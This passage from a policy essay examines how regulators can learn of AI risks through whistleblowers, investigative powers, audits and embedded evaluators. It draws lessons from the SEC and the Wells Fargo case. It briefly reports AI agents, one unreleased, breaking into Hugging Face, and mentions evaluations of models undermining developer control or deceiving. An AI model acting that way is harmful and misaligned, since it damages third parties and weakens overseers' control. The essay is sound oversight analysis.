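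The programme has become less generous. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, of which two people sent about 12,000. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people that year, down from more than $255 million to 47 people a year earlier (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). It then rejected all 24 claims that it decided in the last three months of 2025 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Total payments later recovered slightly, but *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) found that the average award had never been smaller. One or two huge awards can swing a year's total, so the drop does not prove a change of policy, but employees can see from it how uncertain the money is.

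### Wells Fargo: 700 complaints and a reassuring answer

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' knowledge and forged signatures to meet sales targets. Executives wanted each household to hold eight of the bank's products. Many employees complained through the bank's ethics hotline, and its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), saw the number of complaints.

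On 13 January 2010 OCC examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the head of Wells Fargo's branch network, about some 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were cheating the incentive scheme. She replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that the examiners had asked the bank for an analysis or looked for the cause themselves.

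Tolstedt's answer was plausible. Stubben and Welch later found much the same thing, that companies with more internal reports tend to have fewer legal problems. But a supervisor can't work out from an average across a thousand companies what 700 complaints about one subject mean at one bank, and might have found out by reading fifty of them.

The OCC had several more chances to investigate. In 2011 it planned a 66-day review of how the bank paid staff below executive level, then cut this to a 20-day look at the bank's own audit work. In late 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* published two articles on the fake accounts. In January 2014 the OCC told the bank that a "high-level" review had found nothing in the incentive scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. OCC examiners had not tested any of the employees' allegations. They did not assess how the bank oversaw its sales practices until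 2015, the year Los Angeles sued. The OCC fined the bank $35 million in September 2016, more than six and a half years after the meeting with Tolstedt.

Some whistleblowers had also gone directly to the OCC. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its complaints unit passed 14 cases about sales practices to the department that supervised large banks. For eight of them, the OCC's reviewers found no record of what the department had done. Three computer systems held information on whistleblowers, and none tracked a case from arrival to resolution.

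Examiners later told the Treasury's inspector general that they had been short of staff and had trusted the bank's explanations because of its solid reputation. The Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020) concludes that a proper tracking process could have revealed the rise in complaints sooner. It also reports that the bank admitted some of its leaders had played down the problem when examiners finally investigated in 2015. By June 2018 the OCC had made one office responsible for recording and following up whistleblower cases, and required examiners to analyse complaints at least once a year.

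### What a tip needs to be useful

To follow up a tip, a regulator needs staff who understand it, the power to check it against the company's records, and a duty to pursue it until there is an answer. The OCC had experts and could demand almost any document from the bank. But an examiner who accepted Tolstedt's explanation did not have to write down why, and nobody asked again the following month.

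California is weaker on all three counts. Suppose the engineer reports the broken monitor to the Attorney General in March. The Attorney General's office would need someone who can tell a trivial logging fault from a dangerous one. It would then have to get the network records from the company, which can take a long time, as OpenAI's resistance to the office's subpoenas shows. SB 53 does not require the office to do either. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had recommended a designated state office or hotline for AI disclosures, arguing that how the government handles a warning may matter more than protecting the person who gives it.

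The EU's AI Office has set itself deadlines for giving whistleblowers feedback, so cases can't disappear, as more than half of the OCC's did. But the office could still send feedback without having checked anything.

A supervisor could also ask AI companies how many internal safety reports they receive and what the reports are about. Under SB 53, a large developer must share these reports with its directors but does not have to share them with the state. If a company had received 700 complaints about cancelled tests, for example, the supervisor would benefit from knowing that, whatever the company's explanation.

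### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The public argument about AI whistleblowers began in May 2024, when the OpenAI exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign became national news. The agreement would have stopped former employees from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

The agreements may already have kept many former employees quiet by the time OpenAI backed down. According to an online post cited by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The equity Kokotajlo stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

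The open letter "A Right to Warn" followed in June. It asked companies to end such contracts and to set up an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also asked them to tolerate public disclosure where other routes had failed.

### What AI staff know about their options

In a 2025 AIWI survey of insiders at frontier companies, one respondent said a dedicated channel would help "normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing", and another wanted to be sure that using it was authorised. Many current and former staff interviewed around the same time did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another thought quiet damage to their career was more likely than dismissal. These individual remarks do not show how many employees share the same worries.

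OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report AI safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved, and counts isolating someone for speaking up as retaliation. But when AIWI campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish such policies, one of the companies sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University may give better numbers. AIWI has been asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta whether they know where to take a concern and what would stop them from raising it, and it plans to publish a report. Employees choose whether to take part, so those with a grievance or a strong interest in safety may be overrepresented.

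AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously, and all 16 reached the public through journalists. In April 2025, for example, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of them rather than the ones it released. A supervisor would want to know this before a release, but in this case would have learned it from a newspaper.

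The cases don't show that staff will avoid official channels, because several of them came before the AI Office opened its reporting tool and SB 53 took effect. AIWI also relied on public sources, which would not include confidential tips to regulators, so its method favours disclosures to the press. Neither the AI Office nor California appears to have published how many reports it has received.

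### Rewards or protection alone

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's whistleblower directive offers whistleblowers financial rewards. Beri and Baker think an AI whistleblower programme should, and suggest reward percentages similar to the SEC's. Financial motives played a part in 27% of the cases they studied, even though rewards were rarely available, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Rewards may therefore matter less as a motive than as compensation that lets people do what they already think is right without ruining themselves financially.

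In July 2014, by contrast, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, which had replaced the FSA, advised parliament against rewards for whistleblowers after looking at the American programmes. They had seen no evidence that payments brought in more or better information. They argued that rewards would go to a handful of people, do nothing to protect the rest, and require the state to set up a costly system to run them. They also feared that rewards would draw employees away from internal channels, attract opportunists, tempt some people to entrap others, and give defence lawyers an easy way to discredit a witness.

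The regulators' note cited no published research, although the healthcare findings of Dyck and colleagues were already available. Later work has weakened the objection about internal channels, since Wiedman and Zhu found that companies improved them in response to the SEC's programme. American business groups still raise this objection. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the reward at 10% for anyone who sued without first using the company's internal system. The regulators were right that few people get paid, as the SEC's 48 awards show. The 12,000 tips sent by two people also suggest that an agency needs a quick way to set aside worthless ones.

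Rewards would work differently in AI, partly because of the sums involved. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 from the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million. The SEC's own programme would pay nothing, because it requires a penalty above $1 million. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity. The wealth of an employee with that much equity would also depend on the value of the company she was reporting. European fines are large enough that a reward could exceed such a loss. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, and a 10% reward would be €30 million.

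A reward that depends on the penalty also arrives late and may encourage whistleblowers to wait. In three of the healthcare-style cases that Dyck and colleagues describe, the money took five to ten years to arrive. A penalty also usually grows with the damage, so the engineer who reports the broken monitor in March would earn less than one who waits until people fall ill. The SEC counters this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. But someone whose early warning leads to a repair and no penalty still earns nothing, even though this is the best outcome for the public.

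Anonymity is also harder to keep at an AI company, where perhaps a dozen people know that a particular test failed, than at Wells Fargo, where thousands of employees could have complained about sales targets. AIWI reports that in February 2026 insiders described how OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and documents, to work out who could have leaked information to the press. A company could use the same method to look for the source of a tip to a regulator, even where the law forbids retaliation.

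The hardest difference is that many AI risks are matters of judgement. A forged signature is clearly a violation, but OpenAI and the Midas Project could read the same safety framework and disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. A reward programme that pays only for proven violations would favour tips about missing documents and false statements over a researcher's well-founded fear that a test was too weak, while paying for fears would invite speculation. A fixed payment for information that leads to a significant safety repair might be a reasonable compromise, since it would not depend on a fine or grow with the damage. Officials would still have to decide which repairs qualify.

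Some much cheaper measures would also help. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have enough evidence, and let them report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. An hour with an independent expert could spare a researcher months of hesitation over whether something odd in a test result is serious.

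## Powers to look inside AI companies without waiting for a report

A supervisor that relies on incident reports and whistleblowers has to wait for someone else to report a problem. To find problems earlier, it has to inspect companies itself or send someone who can. The EU's AI Office gained legal powers to do this in August 2026. California still relies on the general investigative powers of its Attorney General. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the outsiders who see the most are researchers the companies have invited in.

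### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request information and documents from a provider, access its models to evaluate them, and require it to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a provider can be fined just for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model.

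The European Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident to act. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for any information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can ask for access to source code.

These powers still depend on officials asking the right question. In the invented case of the broken monitor, if the office had requested documents in March, the company would have honestly described the safeguard as working. Testing the model would not have helped either, because the fault was in the company's logging software. The office would have had to request the monitor's records and the raw network logs, then notice that one type of connection was missing. The articles on general-purpose models don't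 mention a power to enter a company's offices or question its engineers under oath, so officials would be less likely than a bank examiner to find the gap while looking for something else.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also helps the AI Office, though it had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The office doesn't have to act on an alert, but can use it as grounds to evaluate the model. If the panel needs information from a provider, it can ask the Commission to request it.

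Experts who follow research on many companies' models could spot a danger that the whole industry has overlooked and so no company would report. They are much less likely to spot a broken monitor at one company.

The AI Office prefers to discuss its questions with a provider in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers. Wilson Sonsini reports that these dialogues may intensify now that enforcement has begun. They resemble the regulatory conversations that Julia Black thought principles-based regulation needed. A provider can explain why it considers a safety margin adequate, and an official can follow up without drafting a legal demand.

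Dialogue can also delay a decision, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors kept gathering evidence until the bank failed. The Commission seems to have moved faster with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports that it planned formal investigations came less than two months after reports that it had questioned the companies. However, its powers may not reach the models that matter most if the act's research exemption covers unreleased models.

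### What California can demand

SB 53 does not give Cal OES or the Attorney General the power to inspect AI companies. It also doesn't let Cal OES require answers to follow-up questions about a report.

However, the Attorney General can investigate under another law. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code allow the head of a state department to investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and to subpoena documents and witnesses. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that the Attorney General can use this power before filing any case. The law must authorise the inquiry, the demand must be reasonably specific, and the records must be relevant. The Attorney General doesn't first have to show that the company has probably broken the law.

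On paper, this comes fairly close to Article 91. When OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card in February, for example, the Attorney General could have subpoenaed the company's monitoring records. But if a company refuses or sends too little, as the state says OpenAI did, the Attorney General has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company's lawyers will treat every later question as part of a possible lawsuit.

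It is less clear whether Cal OES could use the same power. It is an office under the governor, and SB 53 has it receive reports but not enforce rules. If it has questions about the internal-use summaries it reads, it may therefore have to persuade another agency to ask them.

### Auditors under the Illinois and California laws

States can also require companies to hire an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028. Large developers must have the audit done each year, so they presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. An annual audit could catch a skipped test or a missing document. It could also catch the broken monitor, but only if the auditor tested the monitor instead of just reading about it. Even then, the audit might not happen until months after the fault began.

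California passed two laws on auditors in 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses the July 2025 version of the bill, which required auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out any audit required by state law. That version also barred auditors from having any financial interest in a client apart from their fee, and from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

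The audited company would choose and pay the auditor and receive the report, which had to include the results and supporting evidence. The committee's analysis mentions no duty to send the report to the state, and no list of records that the company must open. But an auditor could disclose confidential information in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry from a regulator. It also had to keep its documents for at least 10 years, so investigators could seek those documents if a company had deleted its own records.

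The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of the bill, under which a new commission would write two kinds of standard for auditors to apply. A minimum standard would set out what a company must do to comply with state law, and an advanced standard would describe performance well above that. Auditors with proven expertise could become "independent verification organizations", which would judge companies against the advanced standard. The commission would have seven members, including the Attorney General or a deputy and two members from businesses that develop or use AI.

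Companies have little reason to volunteer for this. The 2025 version of the bill would have given certified companies a presumption against liability if their AI caused harm. The committee's summary of the 2026 version lists no such benefit, and according to the summary, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The laws prepare for compulsory audits by setting out who may perform them and how, but the legislature would still have to require them and decide whether the state sees the results.

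### METR's access at Anthropic

The closest equivalent of a resident bank examiner at an AI company is an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because testing the finished model comes too late and could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. An outsider who only sends prompts to the model also can't check important parts of the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

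On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the team to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

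On 5 November, METR published its first results from this deeper access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A bank supervisor would want this kind of second opinion. Readers of Anthropic's public report could not have produced it, because METR had seen a private version and a large amount of other unpublished data.

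The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how little of that evidence can reach the public. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

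Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under formally worse terms. Their agreement let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had read only its internal risk report. Evaluators with more access will also see more information that a company has good commercial reasons to keep from its competitors. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality could read that evidence without publishing it, which is one reason public reports can't fully replace reports to a supervisor.

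### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a separate subject.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within that run. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring, the work most likely to uncover something like the broken monitor.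 Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's limits most openly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning and study selected evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

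| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations and test records |
| Redaction | Categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
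| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The limit on what Transluce can publish matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public won't hear what it finds there. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not mention any public authority.

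Apollo is restricted in publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitor often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions. OpenAI can reasonably want to stop one employee's guess from appearing as a finding. But staff can know about a problem long before anyone could confirm it to the company's satisfaction, as they did with the fake accounts at Wells Fargo.

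Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

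The rule about conversations may be the most damaging limit, because it keeps employees from quietly mentioning a problem. Resident bank examiners often learn the most from people the bank would not have chosen to speak for it.

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its outside assessors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has whenever it likes. OpenAI wouldn't need to cancel anything, because its pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end unless it agrees to more. Dropping assessors would do some damage to either company's reputation, because both have publicly committed to outside evaluation, including through an accord with the White House. The damage would probably be smallest when the company could plausibly blame a security concern or a change of priorities.

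### What a bank examiner has that an assessor lacks

Unlike a bank examiner, an assessor cannot require a company to hand over a file it would rather not show. The assessor can publish the company's refusal, which gives it some leverage, but the company may prefer to have the report say that access was restricted than to reveal what the file contains.

The examiner also works for the supervisor. If an assessor at the invented AI company found the broken monitor in March, she would tell the company, which would probably fix it within the hour. But if managers put off the repair until after a product launch, her own firm could complain to the company's executives or board, and perhaps publish something months later. An examiner would have to report the problem to an authority that could order the repair. The assessor has no such duty, and if she went to the Attorney General anyway, SB 53's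 special protections would not cover her, because she is not the developer's employee.

One advantage of assessors over examiners is that they can publish their findings, whereas examiners' findings about individual American banks normally stay confidential. In 2010 a customer of Wells Fargo had no way to learn that examiners had asked about 700 complaints. METR could tell the public within weeks that it doubted part of Anthropic's assessment. It also understands frontier models better than most state agencies currently can. A law could combine these strengths by requiring companies to admit qualified assessors, protecting the assessors' access and sending their unredacted findings to the supervisor.

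### Proposals in Sacramento and Washington

California's Government Operations Agency recommended steps in this direction in a November 2026 report, prepared with four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California, the report recommends independent safety testing and verification of companies throughout training, development and deployment, including for unreleased models. It also recommends wider incident reporting and verified plans for shutting models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

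The legislature has not enacted these recommendations. The shutdown power would also depend heavily on the other powers, because an official would need to know within hours that an agent is attacking a water system, for example, as well as which model it is and which company is running it. In the Hugging Face break-in, neither the victim nor, by the state's account, OpenAI knew at first whose agents were responsible. The plan relies on outside verifiers rather than state inspectors, so legislators would need to decide whether verifiers must alert the state when they find something urgent.

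Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft of a federal bill, with one Republican backer, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is one of three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Of the measures under discussion, the bill comes closest to resident bank examination, because its evaluators would answer to an authority that could act on their findings. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and Congress has passed none of the three proposals.

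### Cost, capture, leaks and false reassurance

Inspection needs many skilled people. Placing ten government evaluators at each of six large developers would take 60 specialists. At $500,000 each per year, they would cost $30 million a year, or $5 million per company. That is 1% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large under SB 53, and a trivial amount for OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies could pay it through a levy, much as American national banks already fund their supervisor through fees.

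Finding auditors and inspectors would be harder. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. That was a fair description and a reason to start with the largest developers, but not a reason to wait, since auditors and inspectors learn the work largely by doing it.

Another worry is that inspectors will come to see things as the company does. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence tests that the law applies to accountants. METR's published doubts about Anthropic's threshold are some evidence of independence, though the disagreement was mild and did not overturn the company's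 main conclusion. Government examiners can also adopt a company's view, as the OCC's trust in Wells Fargo showed. Rotating staff between companies and limiting job moves would help in both cases, and AB 1405's 12-month rule is a start.

Giving outsiders access creates more ways for secrets to leak. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models in March. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. It also limits what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Working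 on the company's own premises and devices, as OpenAI's assessors will, reduces the risk further. The risk is real, but thousands of employees already have some of the same information, so it is mainly a reason to arrange access carefully rather than to refuse it.

False reassurance is harder to guard against. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a check on Anthropic could help the company evade real oversight. Politicians might decide they need no inspectors because assessors are already inside. The FSA's letters to RBS gave similar reassurance, calling the bank's governance effective on very thin evidence. Assessors can best guard against this by publishing what they could not see. Transluce has promised to list every access request that OpenAI refuses, and METR's November report opens with a summary of Anthropic's redactions. These disclosures help careful readers, but a minister or governor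 may hear only that independent experts have been inside the company and found the risk low.
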